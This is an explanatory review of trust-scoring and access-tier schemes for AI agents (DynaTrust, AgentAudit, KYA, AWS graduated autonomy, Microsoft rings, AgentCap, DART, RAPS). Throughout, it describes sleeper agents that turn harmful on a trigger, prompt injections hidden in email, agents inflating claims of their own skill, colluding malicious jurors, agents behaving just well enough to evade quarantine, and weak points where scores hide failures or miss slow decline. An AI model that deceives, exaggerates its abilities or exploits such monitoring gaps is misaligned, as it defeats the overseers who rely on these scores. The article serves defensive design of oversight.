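With k = 10, an agent that fails 2% of the time settles at 0.83, and meeting a 95% threshold requires getting about 99.5% of its work right. Over a long enough record, the penalty has the same effect as a higher threshold, which is easier to explain to the jeweller. The penalty's advantage is that the score falls quickly after an agent turns bad. The paper also analyses a version in which penalties escalate with each violation, so any constant violation rate above zero eventually drives the score to zero. This might suit deliberate rule-breaking, but language models make occasional unintended mistakes, so a busy honest agent would eventually lose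 its access.

Unequal steps don't guarantee a fast response, either. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a shared memory system for agents, good signals add 0.01 to 0.02 to a score and bad ones subtract 0.02 to 0.03, but these steps shrink as signals accumulate. Flagged content lowers a newcomer's score by 0.03, but lowers the score of an agent with 1,000 past signals by less than 0.003. The system therefore reacts most slowly to the agents with the longest records, which is fine only if their behavior doesn't change.

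The most detailed test of asymmetric scoring comes from Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*. They wanted to catch sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. A small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. If the instruction looks doubtful, a jury of other agents votes on it, and each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The verdict then updates the sender's Beta score:

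α ← α + ω  after a safe instruction
β ← β + ωΨ  after an unsafe one

The score is α/(α + β). The factor ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is the extra penalty for unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues say only that Ψ is much greater than 1, so the result is hard to reproduce. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and starts a replacement with the same role but without its memory.

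The experiments ran four multi-agent frameworks on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five ordinary coding tasks for every attack prompt. The most interesting comparison is with immediate isolation after one failed check.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
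| *DynaTrust* | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

So the score gave up a little security and recovered almost all of the lost work. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction without history, blocked 48.7%. (The abstract puts the improvement over AgentShield at 41.7%, which doesn't match these averages.)

Most of the protection came from checking each instruction, and the trust history improved on that. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, the version without trust history still blocked about 80% of attacks, and it flagged nearly 7% of harmless tasks.

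A 100-turn case study also shows that an asymmetric score can be slow to trigger isolation. The sleeper agent's score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and the system didn't isolate the agent until turn 69. Its replacement had a score of about 0.95 almost at once. That score is reasonable if the fault was in the memory that the system discarded, but if the fault was in the model, the replacement has the same fault and a high score. Li and colleagues also concede that a group of malicious jurors could protect one another, and they haven't yet tested the method outside the laboratory.

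### What an average can hide

A composite score combines several measures into one. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), an open-source project from an internship programme at India's technology ministry, scores ten parts of an agent's run from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. It gives 15% of the weight to whether the agent's instructions stayed intact, 15% to whether its tools returned correct results, and 8% to security.

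With those weights, an agent that scores 100 on everything else and zero on security would average 92. Nag and colleagues therefore cap the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to tool results or execution integrity (whether the run followed the expected path) scores 29.9 or less. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* similarly combines a weighted score over the last 50 actions with a separate safety floor.

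The cap can produce odd results. An agent with perfect marks elsewhere gets 94.4 if its security score is 30, but only 30 if its security score is 29.9. A failure of instruction integrity, one of the two most heavily weighted parts, doesn't trigger the cap, so an agent whose instructions an attacker had replaced could in principle still score 85.

Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. GPT-5 averaged 95 on seven tasks but hit the cap of 30 on the other two, a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules) and an email with hidden instructions. The cap kept a bad component from being hidden within a single task's score, but averaging across all nine tasks gave GPT-5 a decent overall score of 80.6, which hid the two failures.

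On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91, although the framework's separate behaviour label was "Unsafe_Compliance", meaning that the agent understood the malicious instruction and carried it out. GPT-5 scored 30 with the label "Safe_by_incompetence", meaning that the agent avoided harm because it failed to understand the task. Either the scores or the labels must be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, and each model tried each task only once, so the experiment can't support a ranking of the models. It does give a good reason to keep the components and labels next to the total.

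The labels also distinguish agents that need different treatment. Sarvam 105B averaged 57.6 and Llama 3.3 70B 45.7. The label for complying with a malicious instruction appears four times for Sarvam and twice for Llama, which more often failed to do the task. More training on the tools might fix Llama's problem but could make an agent like Sarvam more dangerous. For the same reason, an organisation may want to score each skill separately.

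A composite score requires more stability than any of its parts, because its weights must also stay suitable as the agent's work changes. Nag and colleagues say their weights still need calibration.

### Conduct and inherent risk

Unlike these scores, which are based on what an agent did, an inherent-risk score measures how much harm the agent could do with the tools and data it can reach, and it needs no history. *KYA* (Know Your Agents; Quadri, 2026) proposes an inherent-risk score from 0 to 100, where a higher number means more risk.

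The score adds points for features of the agent's definition. On Quadri's default weights, the refund agent would get 5 points as a base, 4 for its payment tool, 6 for write access, 20 for handling financial data and 10 because humans approve only some of its actions. The total is 45, which is in the "medium" band. If the shop removed all human approval, the 10 would become 30 and the total would be 65, which is "high". Dangerous combinations then multiply the total. The multiplier for an autonomous agent with write access in live use is 1.3, which would raise the 65 to 84.5, just short of "critical".

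That calculation doesn't use the 196 correct refunds, so a flawless agent and a terrible one with the same definition get the same inherent-risk score. In terms of Cheng and colleagues' risk formula, conduct helps to estimate the probability of damage, while inherent risk is closer to the size of the damage. A rule that grants wide access to any agent scoring over 70 makes sense for a conduct score, but if software applied it to *KYA*'s static score, the most dangerous agents would get wide access.

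*KYA* does include conduct, in two separate ways. One is a trust score that starts at 50, where high is good. It loses 3 points for an attempt to use a tool outside the agent's approved list, 10 for a data leak and 15 for an attempt to reach another customer's data, and it recovers with time. The other adds up to 50 points to the inherent-risk score for recent misbehaviour:

extra risk = min(50, Σ w · log₂(1 + c))

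Here c is the number of violations of one kind, by default over the past 24 hours, and w is the weight for that kind. The formula doesn't divide by the number of actions, so ten violations in ten actions count the same as ten in 10,000. The logarithm also reduces the effect of repetition, so fifty violations add less than six times as much as one. Quadri's goal is for an agent with one forbidden tool call and one leak to look worse than an agent with ten forbidden calls. The formula achieves this only if a leak has at least about two and a half times the weight of a forbidden call.

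Quadri acknowledges that the weights come from expert judgement, published guidance and security testing, and have not been calibrated against real incidents. The worked examples also give little reason to trust the exact numbers. The paper describes the same loan-review agent as fully autonomous in one place and partly supervised in another, a difference of 20 points before any multiplier, but gives it a score of 77 both times.

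An inherent-risk score still has the advantage that it can respond as soon as an agent changes. If the shop gives the refund agent a new payment tool, the score can rise before the agent makes any mistakes with it. The method assumes that the written definition captures what matters about the agent. *KYA* fingerprints 18 fields of that definition, including the prompt, the model name and the tools, and raises an alert when any of them changes. But none of the scoring factors depends on the prompt's wording, so an edit telling the agent to approve every complaint would trigger the alert and leave the score at 45. If the supplier changed how the model behaves without changing its name, the fingerprint would not even trigger an alert.

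## How does a score change what an agent may do?

The kettle shop's 95% bar for larger refunds is enough for one tool. An agent with a dozen tools needs rules for which tools it gets at each score and how quickly it gains and loses them. AWS and Microsoft have published designs for such rules, and two research papers examine particular rules in more detail.

### Four tiers at AWS

AWS says most teams give an agent either full access, which is dangerous, or read-only access, which wastes most of what the agent could do. Its design, which it calls graduated autonomy, uses access tiers, which are named levels of permissions that an agent enters or leaves as the agent's score changes.

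The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy, or whether the agent completes its tasks correctly, makes up 25%. Safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each, and efficiency makes up 15%. Safety includes staying within the permitted tools, consistency is how closely the agent's tool use matches its usual pattern, and compliance includes the quality of the agent's reasoning before it acts.

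| Tier | Score | What the agent may do | Score needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only | None |
| T2: Supervised | 41 to 70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions | 46 |
| T3: Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 |
| T4: Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with an audit only afterwards | 96 |

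Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in testing. To move up, its score must stay five points above the bottom of the next tier for 50 actions in a row. Each of those 50 scores is an average over 50 actions, so one promotion can depend on 99 actions. An agent moves down the first time its score falls below its tier's range.

The five-point margin stops an agent from switching repeatedly between tiers, an approach engineers call hysteresis. Without the margin, the refund agent could gain and lose the payment tool several times a day if its score moved between 70 and 72. With it, the agent drops to T2 the first time its score reaches 70 and stays there until it has held a score above 76. Two agents with the same score can therefore have different access. An agent at 73 is in T3 if its score fell from 80 and in T2 if it rose from 60.

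Slow promotion and fast demotion make sense if a wrong promotion does more harm than a wrong demotion. If the shop promotes a bad agent, money goes to the wrong people, whereas if it demotes a good one, staff have to approve some refunds by hand. Li and colleagues, with sleeper agents in mind, add that if trust returns slowly, an agent that has revealed itself can't quickly regain its influence.

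Fifty actions is still a short trial. An agent that fails on 6% of its actions has about a 5% chance of completing 50 without a failure, and one that fails on 2% has a 36% chance.

Demotion can also be slower than AWS's word "immediate" suggests, because the tier changes at once but the score falls gradually. Suppose an agent in T3 has a score of 85 and then starts scoring zero on all five measures. Each failure replaces an older action that averaged 85, so the score falls by 1.7 points each time. The agent has to fail nine times before its score drops below 71. If each failure is a $200 refund, that could cost the shop $1,800.

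### Why safety needs its own floor

On its own, AWS's weighted average would hide a dangerous agent just as *AgentAudit*'s would without its cap. Suppose an agent scores 40 on safety and 100 on everything else:

0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 100 = 88

That puts the agent in the "Trusted" tier, where it may execute and modify. Even with a safety score of zero, it would average 80, which is enough for promotion into that tier.

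The average also falls slowly when only safety gets worse. If the agent with a score of 85 starts scoring zero on safety but keeps up its other results, each action lowers the average by 0.34 points, and the agent takes 42 actions to leave T3.

If an agent's safety score falls below AWS's separate floor, the system demotes the agent regardless of its average and reinstalls the last version known to be stable. A detected injection (text an attacker planted to give the agent new instructions) also triggers a demotion. AWS doesn't give a value for the floor, but the value affects whether an agent is demoted. With a floor of 30, the agent in the example would stay in T3.

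Human judgement also affects the safety score. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score can't be higher than 70. This makes sensible use of information a company already has, but it depends on operators seeing proposals. In T4 nobody reviews an action until after it has happened, so this signal is weakest for the agents with the most access.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) turns the floor into a general rule. An agent gets a permission c only if

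combined score ≥ θ(c), and each required component ℓ ≥ θ(c, ℓ)

where each θ is a threshold that the designer sets. The shop might require a combined score of 80 and a safety score of 90 for the payment tool, but only a combined score of 40 for looking up an order. The system recalculates the result at every step, so the permission ends as soon as one condition fails. This fits access to the task more closely than four tiers can. It also leaves someone at the shop with many more thresholds to choose and defend.

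### Rules outside the agent

A tier in a database restricts an agent only if something enforces it. AWS checks each tool call in two places. Fast filters inside the agent's process look for known injection phrases, passwords in the call's arguments and destructive operations. AWS expects these filters to miss some things. The call then goes through a gateway outside the agent, where a policy engine checks it against access rules written in the Cedar language.

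Cedar has rules that permit actions and rules that forbid them. The engine denies anything that no rule permits, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. Suppose three departments at the shop have each written a rule that lets the refund agent make payments. One prohibition is enough to stop those payments, without anyone having to find and edit the three rules. The emergency stop is likewise a single rule that forbids everything.

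AWS moves agents between tiers by adding and removing such prohibitions. An agent on probation has one that blocks all writing, executing and deleting. Promotion removes it and demotion restores it. The shop should therefore review an agent's old permissions before promoting it, since a carelessly granted permission that the prohibition has blocked for months will take effect once the prohibition is gone.

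When several agents handle a task in turn, the action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the delegation chain. If an intake agent in T1 asks a refund agent in T3 to make a payment, the gateway treats the payment as a T1 action and blocks it. A less trusted agent therefore can't get around its limits by asking a more trusted one. However, a new intake agent has to start in T1, so every refund that comes through it is blocked until it earns a promotion. The lowest-tier rule also doesn't protect against bad information. If both agents are in T3 and the intake agent leaves the replacement blender out of its summary, the refund agent still pays out the $120.

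In this design, every change to the prompt, configuration or tools goes through a set of tests before release. The tests include attacks, and a single unauthorised tool call during those attacks blocks the release. This would help the shop that edits its prompt every Monday. But AWS doesn't describe resetting the score after a new version passes, so an edited agent would apparently keep the tier the previous version earned.

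This architecture comes from a vendor, AWS, which offers the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template. AWS reports no measurements of how agents behaved under them, so its account doesn't show whether T3 agents are safer than T2 agents.

### Microsoft's rings

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. In *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), mosiddi, a Microsoft employee, described a trust score from 0 to 1,000 and four "rings" of privilege. The rings come from computer processors, where the operating system's core runs in ring 0 and ordinary programs run in outer rings. An agent with 900 points or more entered Ring 0, which gave it full access to the system and let it modify policies.

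That last permission is a serious flaw. A policy engine sits outside the agent so that the agent can't change the rules. An agent with 900 points could have changed them, possibly including the rule that sets what 900 points allows.

Microsoft's current documentation no longer assigns Ring 0 by score. *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification dated 17 May, requires a human engineer to approve Ring 0 operations and expresses scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

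| Ring | April description | May draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more: full access, can modify policies | Never by score; a human must attest |
| 1 | 700 or more: elevated tools, coordination of other agents | Above 0.95, plus consensus: actions that can't be undone |
| 2 | 400 or more: standard tools within its assigned scope | Above 0.60: reversible actions |
| 3 | Below 400: read-only, isolated | All others: read-only |

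The thresholds for Rings 1 and 2 rose as well. mosiddi says that organisations can change all the ring definitions, so a company that copied the April numbers should check them.

The draft sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them. Microsoft's *Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (2026), a record of the design decision, explains that fixed job roles don't capture reversibility, current risk or the decay of trust. Reversibility is worth considering, but it leaves out the size of the loss. If the shop can't get money back once it has paid a customer, a $4 refund and a $4,000 refund both need Ring 1, so the shop would still want its dollar limits.

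Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* explains what determines the 0 to 1,000 score and how quickly it can change. Compliance with policy makes up 35% of the score, success at tasks 25%, the absence of anomalies 25% and valid identity credentials 15%. (Another of the toolkit's documents, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, refers to five dimensions instead of four.) The score can rise by at most 50 points a day, an agent must wait at least seven days for a promotion, and after a violation the score recovers by 10 points a day.

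According to the guide, violations lower an agent's score immediately. A policy violation takes 50 points off the compliance component, but that component is 35% of the total, so the total falls by only 17.5 points. At 10 points a day, the agent regains them in two days. A failed task takes 100 points off a component weighted at 25%, which lowers the total by 25 points, more than a policy violation does.

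Twenty violations would bring the compliance component to zero. An agent with perfect marks elsewhere would still have 650 points, which leaves it in the "Standard" tier. Under the guide's settings for an ordinary business, it could still send email. This is the same weakness as the 88 in AWS's average. The guide's own safeguard is to suspend an agent as soon as the system detects an anomaly, but this helps only if the detector treats those violations as anomalous.

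The score also decays without positive signals. According to mosiddi, an agent that was trusted last week and has been silent since gradually becomes untrusted. The guide describes a much gentler decay. An idle agent loses nothing for seven days and then two points a day, so an agent with 750 points that is idle for a month ends up with 704. Inactivity alone can't take an agent in the "Trusted" tier below 500, so planned downtime doesn't lock it out.

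A small difference in thresholds can change what a new agent may do. mosiddi says that new agents start in Ring 3, while the guide gives a new agent with registered credentials and a verified human sponsor 600 points, enough for Ring 2 under the April thresholds. In the May draft, Ring 2 requires a score above 0.60. Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, requires 0.60 or more. If a developer converts 600 points to 0.60, such an agent can write files on its first day under the tutorial's threshold but not under the May draft's.

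Delegation narrows access here too. A parent agent can pass on only permissions it has, and under the May draft a child's ring can't be more privileged than its parent's. When an agent creates another, the new agent starts with 70% of its creator's score. If the creator has 900, the new agent starts with 630, and any agent it creates at that score starts with 441.

The May draft describes quarantine for misbehaving agents but notes that the reference software doesn't enforce it yet. A post by Microsoft (2026) offers a "soft block" that lets an agent act outside its declared plan but lowers its trust score. That might be fine for an unexpected file search, but after an unexpected payment, lowering the score wouldn't recover the shop's money.

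Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* reports more than 9,500 software tests and a delay of less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of policy checks. These results don't show whether agents with scores above a threshold cause less harm than agents below it, and none of Microsoft's documents here reports measuring that.

### Losing trust faster than earning it

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives exact numbers for how fast a score should move. AgentCap requires a signed token for nearly everything an agent does. The agent proposes a tool call and states its purpose, and a policy engine either denies the call or issues a token that covers only that kind of action. In the paper's example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

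The engine checks seven conditions before it issues a token, including whether the agent has completed the required earlier steps and whether a payment's recipient came from a trusted source. The agent's trust score t, between 0 and 1, is one of the seven. It changes after each outcome:

t ← t + 0.01 × (1 − t)  after a normal outcome
t ← 0.7 × t  after an anomalous one

An agent starts with a score of 0.8. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. After the second anomaly, the agent loses the authority to write. After the third, the engine revokes all the agent's tokens and puts it in a sandbox.

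The way back is long. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After three anomalies that gap is 0.7256, and a score of 0.8 requires a gap of 0.2, so the agent needs enough normal outcomes n to satisfy

0.7256 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2

which works out to 129. Even that assumes someone lets the agent out, because the engine issues no tokens to an agent in the sandbox, and without tokens it can't produce normal outcomes.

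Under this rule, an anomaly lowers a score of 0.8 by 0.24 and a normal outcome raises it by 0.002, so an agent needs about 120 normal outcomes for every anomaly to stay at 0.8 on average. The refund agent, with 2% of its refunds wrong, would average about 0.62 if the shop counted each wrong refund as an anomaly. The example bank policy requires 0.8 for sending money, so it would block this agent from making payments most of the time. The jeweller might be happy with that, but the kettle shop, which chose 95% as its bar, probably wouldn't be.

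Denied requests also count as anomalies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count them because an agent looking for gaps in the policy will collect denials, and the falling score makes its attempts visible. But an honest agent can also be denied, for example if it tries to send money before checking the balance. Under the bank policy, one such mistake lowers the score to 0.56, which is too low for sending money. If the agent then tries the payment twice more, both requests fail and lower the score further, and the agent ends up in the sandbox even though it never sent any money.

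Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations of the rule, changing one setting at a time.

| Setting | Values tested | Anomalies before sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trust lost per anomaly | 0.1 to 0.7 | 10 down to 1 |
| Recovery rate | 0.005 to 0.05 | 3 |
| Threshold for partial loss of access | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 |
| Threshold for the sandbox | 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 down to 2 |
| Starting trust | 0.6 to 1.0 | 2 up to 4 |

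In every trial, repeated anomalies put the agent in the sandbox, and the one legitimate request went through. Most of this follows from the formula. For instance, an agent that starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 10% of its trust per anomaly first drops below 0.3 at the tenth anomaly (0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.28). The sweep is useful for choosing settings, but it can't measure how often honest agents end up in the sandbox, because that depends on how often real work produces anomalies.

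The recovery rate matters when bad outcomes are far apart, even though it looks unimportant in the table. An agent that has one anomaly at a score of 0.8 needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. If it misbehaves only once in every 80 actions, its score recovers fully each time and it never reaches the sandbox.

In larger tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, attacks on an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time without AgentCap and never with it. AgentCap also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack. These results cover all seven conditions together. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran separate scenarios for several parts of the system, such as delegation and forbidden combinations of permissions, but none for the trust score, so the score's share of the protection is unknown.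 It may be small, because a check on where a payment's recipient came from can stop a first attack before any bad conduct has lowered the score.

### When an agent gets worse slowly

The fastest way to demote an agent is to react to a sudden fall in its score. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* tests a rule that does this, called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, and measures its benefits and what it misses.

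The rule first combines three numbers between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Readiness determines which of six levels of authority an agent has, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. An agent moves up one level after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. When readiness falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval, the agent drops straight to the level its new readiness supports, if that is lower. The study compares this with a symmetric rule, which requires three consecutive readings beyond the 0.05 margin to move an agent one level in either direction.

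The researchers generated 100 synthetic traces rather than running any agents. Each trace had 100 intervals of made-up values for trust, stability and risk. Conditions suddenly worsened at interval 40 and began to improve at interval 60.

When the drop was sudden, the asymmetric rule worked as intended. It cut authority in the same interval as the drop in every trace, while the symmetric rule took 2.00 intervals longer. It also raised authority again sooner, after an average of 10.72 intervals of recovery, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric rule.

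The asymmetric rule's faster recovery is probably due at least in part to how the study measured it. The study timed the first step up, which requires less readiness from an agent at a lower level, and the asymmetric rule often left agents lower than the symmetric rule did. In 65 of the 99 traces where the comparison was possible, agents took the first step at the same time under both rules. A drawback of the asymmetric rule is that 55.5% of its promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

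The researchers then spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 bad intervals an agent spent with more authority than its readiness supported.

| Time over which conditions got worse | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 |

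The rule that was best for a sudden drop became the worse of the two. Over 10 or 20 intervals, it never lowered any agent's authority. Over 5 intervals, it lowered authority in only four traces, and each of those still contained one drop of more than 0.10.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has a readiness of 0.60, which supports level 3, and loses 0.03 in each of the next ten intervals, ending at 0.30, which supports only level 1. Because no single drop is larger than 0.10, the asymmetric rule keeps the agent at level 3, and would do so even if its readiness kept falling to zero at the same pace. If the agent had lost the 0.30 at once, the same rule would have moved it to level 1 immediately. The symmetric rule compares each reading with the boundary of the agent's current level, so it eventually moves the agent down to level 2. That is still one level too high, which is why the symmetric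 rule also left excess authority in place for about half of the bad period.

Making the rule more sensitive wouldn't solve this. In the slowest version of the test, readiness fell by about 0.015 per interval on average, but random variation in the risk input alone can change readiness by up to 0.03 between two intervals. A threshold low enough to catch the decline would therefore also demote agents whose condition hadn't changed. The rule can detect the decline only by comparing an agent's current readiness with the readiness its level requires.

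The researchers suggest combining an immediate cut after a sharp drop with a fallback that lowers authority whenever readiness stays below the agent's level. They haven't tested the combination. AWS's design already has something like the fallback, because it demotes an agent whose score reaches the bottom of its tier, however slowly it fell.

The exact figures are specific to this simulation. The traces come from one random number stream, and the six levels have no real permissions attached. The study also defines excess authority by its own readiness score, so an interval with excess authority doesn't mean that anything went wrong. The missed decline is more general because it follows from the rule itself. A refund agent whose accuracy slips by half a percentage point a week, perhaps because the shop keeps adding products that its instructions don't cover, would never set off an alarm for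 sudden drops. After 20 weeks, its accuracy would have fallen from 98% to 88%, and it could still be sending $200 refunds on its own.

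## How should reputation guide the choice of agent for a task?

After access rules determine which of the shop's agents may handle a task, a router still has to pick one. Suppose a customer disputes a refused refund and three agents may settle disputes. The one with the best record has twelve customers waiting. Another is available now and describes itself as excellent at disputes. The third costs a fifth as much to run as the others. The router has to weigh each agent's record, claimed skill, cost and workload.

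### Claims, costs and queues

Any agent can claim to be skilled. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, some of which inflated their own quality scores. Sending work to the agent with the highest claimed score produced a result of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for picking at random. In a test with real Claude models, routing by claims also did worse than random choice, scoring 8.90 against 9.30. If the worst agents exaggerate most, a router that relies on claims picks them every time, whereas a random one sometimes picks a good agent. Routing by independently verified quality scores came close to the best possible choice. The effect depends on some agents exaggerating, so a company that wrote all its own agents' descriptions is at less risk, though its staff may still overrate the agents.

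Cost is easier to compare once the shop puts a price on mistakes. Say one agent costs 10 cents per refund and gets 10% wrong, and another costs 50 cents and gets 5% wrong. On a $40 refund, the expected cost including mistakes is $4.10 for the first and $2.50 for the second. On a $4 refund it is 50 cents and 70 cents, so the agent with the worse record is the better choice. (Averages like these are a poor guide when a single mistake could ruin the shop.)

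Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, measured a similar trade-off for a single agent by varying the resources it could use. In a 240-run experiment, the more generous policy raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su calculates that the extra spending improves the return per dollar only if the cheap setup succeeds less than 21% of the time (1 ÷ 4.8). This calculation assigns zero value to a failed task, but a wrong refund harms the shop, so the shop should pay for the more reliable setup even when the cheap one succeeds well over 21% of the time.

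Workload needs an exchange rate too, because the router has to decide how long a customer should wait for a better agent. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, state the rate explicitly. Each agent keeps a queue and compares itself with its neighbours. For passing a task from agent i to agent j, the routing score is

(queue of i − queue of j) + V × (success rate of j − success rate of i)

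The queues include work in progress, and the success rates are Beta scores for that type of task. An agent passes the task to the neighbour with the highest score if that score is above 1, and otherwise does the task itself. Suppose agent A has 3 disputes waiting and a 60% success rate, while B has 12 waiting and 80%. With V = 20, B's score is −9 + 4 = −5, so A keeps the dispute. With V = 80, it is −9 + 16 = 7, so A passes the dispute to B.

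Setting V to zero switches off the record and changes nothing else, so the experiment isolates the record's effect. A pool of three different small models solved 44.3% of a set of competition maths problems with V = 0 and 73.6% with V = 80. As expected, V made little difference in pools where every agent ran the same model.

The 29-point gain from reputation came in a pool where one model solved only 6% of these problems alone and another solved 66%. With V = 80, the strongest model gave about 99% of the final answers. Three copies of that model scored 71.4%, only three problems fewer out of 140 than the mixed pool. On the two other benchmarks, the mixed pool did no better than the three copies. The router mostly used the record to avoid the weak agents, and an operator who could see the same record might have switched them off. The record would be more useful in a pool where operators come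 and go and nobody is in charge of removing weak agents. Huang and colleagues also froze the success rates before the test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents that win work early keep adding to their records.

### Reputation as a gentle nudge in DART

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, combine reputation with skill and load in a system where a central orchestrator splits up a job and assigns the parts. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, a list of strengths in ten skills, and a load, which is the share of its capacity already in use. The suitability of an agent for a task is

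λ₁ × match + λ₂ × reputation × match − λ₃ × load

The three weights add up to 1. Multiplying reputation by match means that a good record doesn't help an agent with the wrong skills. Match is the cosine similarity between the agent's skills and the task's requirements, so it compares their proportions and ignores their overall levels. If a task needs two skills equally, an agent rated 0.1 in both matches it as well as one rated 0.9 in both, so the choice between them has to depend on reputation.

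DART draws an agent at random, with probabilities proportional to e^suitability, so that less suitable agents still get some work. The draw favours suitable agents only weakly. Match, reputation and load all lie between 0 and 1, so the best possible agent scores only 1 more than the worst, which makes it at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to get the task. Between two idle, perfectly matched agents, with equal weights, the one with a reputation of 0.9 is about 14% more likely to be picked than the one with 0.5.

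After each task, the orchestrator updates the agent's reputation:

new = η × old + (1 − η) × (performance − κ × lifetime failure rate − μ × recent anomaly rate)

This score is a moving average with two penalties. Performance combines success, quality, skill match and a verification result, with a deduction for lateness. The anomaly rate covers the last few tasks and uses nearly the same measures, so a failed task counts against the agent three times.

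Kumal and colleagues tested the design with 19 agents on 150 tasks from AgentBench, a set of tasks that require tools. They added the system's parts step by step and ran each version five times.

| Version | Tasks completed (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Skill match only | 89.1% ± 2.1 |
| Skill match and reputation | 90.4% ± 1.9 |
| Skill match, reputation and load | 90.9% ± 3.1 |
| Full system without incentives | 90.1% ± 1.5 |
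| Full system without anomaly detection | 91.6% ± 2.5 |
| Full system | 93.3% ± 2.3 |

Reputation added 1.3 points, or two tasks in 150. With five runs per version and this much variation between runs, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The full system's lead of 4.3 points over skill matching is harder to attribute to chance, but most of it appears only when incentives and anomaly detection are added. It isn't clear how removing the incentive could lower the result by three points, because it is a payment to the agent that appears in neither the selection formula nor the reputation update.

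In a second simulation, three extra agents behaved well until round 30 and then started corrupting their work. One corrupted all of its work, and the others corrupted 70% and 60% of theirs. The success rate fell from 100% to 87.6%, then recovered to 99.8% once all three were removed. Removing the most careful one took 20 rounds. A separate quarantine rule removed them. It permanently expels any agent whose average anomaly score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65, whatever its rank.

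The selection formula seems to have done very little to keep tasks away from the three bad agents. They received 12.4% of the tasks in the first 50 rounds. Picking at random from the agents not yet in quarantine would have given them about 11%, if every round had the same number of tasks. Kumal and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the quarantine rule might behave just well enough to avoid quarantine.

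### First-hand and second-hand evidence in RAPS

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, propose a system called RAPS that has no central orchestrator. An agent that finishes a step publishes its result without addressing it to anyone. Every other agent has a standing description of the work it takes. A piece of software called a broker, one per agent, then chooses recipients in two steps:

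1. Keep the one to three agents whose descriptions best match the message, provided the similarity is above 0.5.
2. Drop any of them whose misbehaviour score is 0.7 or more.

Unlike most reputation scores in this field, a higher score here is worse. The broker ranks agents only by how well they match, then filters them by reputation. A message can therefore end up with no recipient. For example, if the broker keeps only the best match and the filter rejects that agent for its score of 0.8, the broker never considers the runner-up.

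Each agent keeps its own scores for the agents it deals with. When it receives work back, a language model checks the work and records a 1 for misbehaviour, such as a factual error, or a 0 if the work is useful. These results are combined into a Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. On first-hand evidence alone, a new agent's score starts at 0.50, rises to 0.68 after one bad result and reaches 0.77 after a second, which excludes the agent. An agent that gets half its work wrong will score around 0.5 and usually avoid exclusion. The filter can remove a terrible agent, but it can't help the broker choose between a good agent and a mediocre one.

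Gathering first-hand evidence is slow, so an agent can also ask its peers. It multiplies their counts of good and bad outcomes by a discount ω between 0 and 1, then adds the results to its own counts. Suppose the refund agent has seen 2 bad and 8 good results from a translation agent, for a score of 0.20, and a peer reports 4 bad and 6 good. With ω = 0.1, the counts become 2.4 and 8.6, and the score rises to 0.22.

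Peers can lie, so the agent compares each report with what it already believes. It accepts a report if the difference between the two is small relative to their combined uncertainty, or if the peer has been a reliable reporter before. (As printed, the rule for reliable reporters favours those whose reports fail the comparison more often, which must be a mistake.) The comparison makes it harder to distort a reputation with false reports, but it can also reject honest bad news, because a peer that has just watched a trusted agent go wrong will report something surprising. A peer also hands over its whole record each time, so asking twice counts the same outcomes twice.

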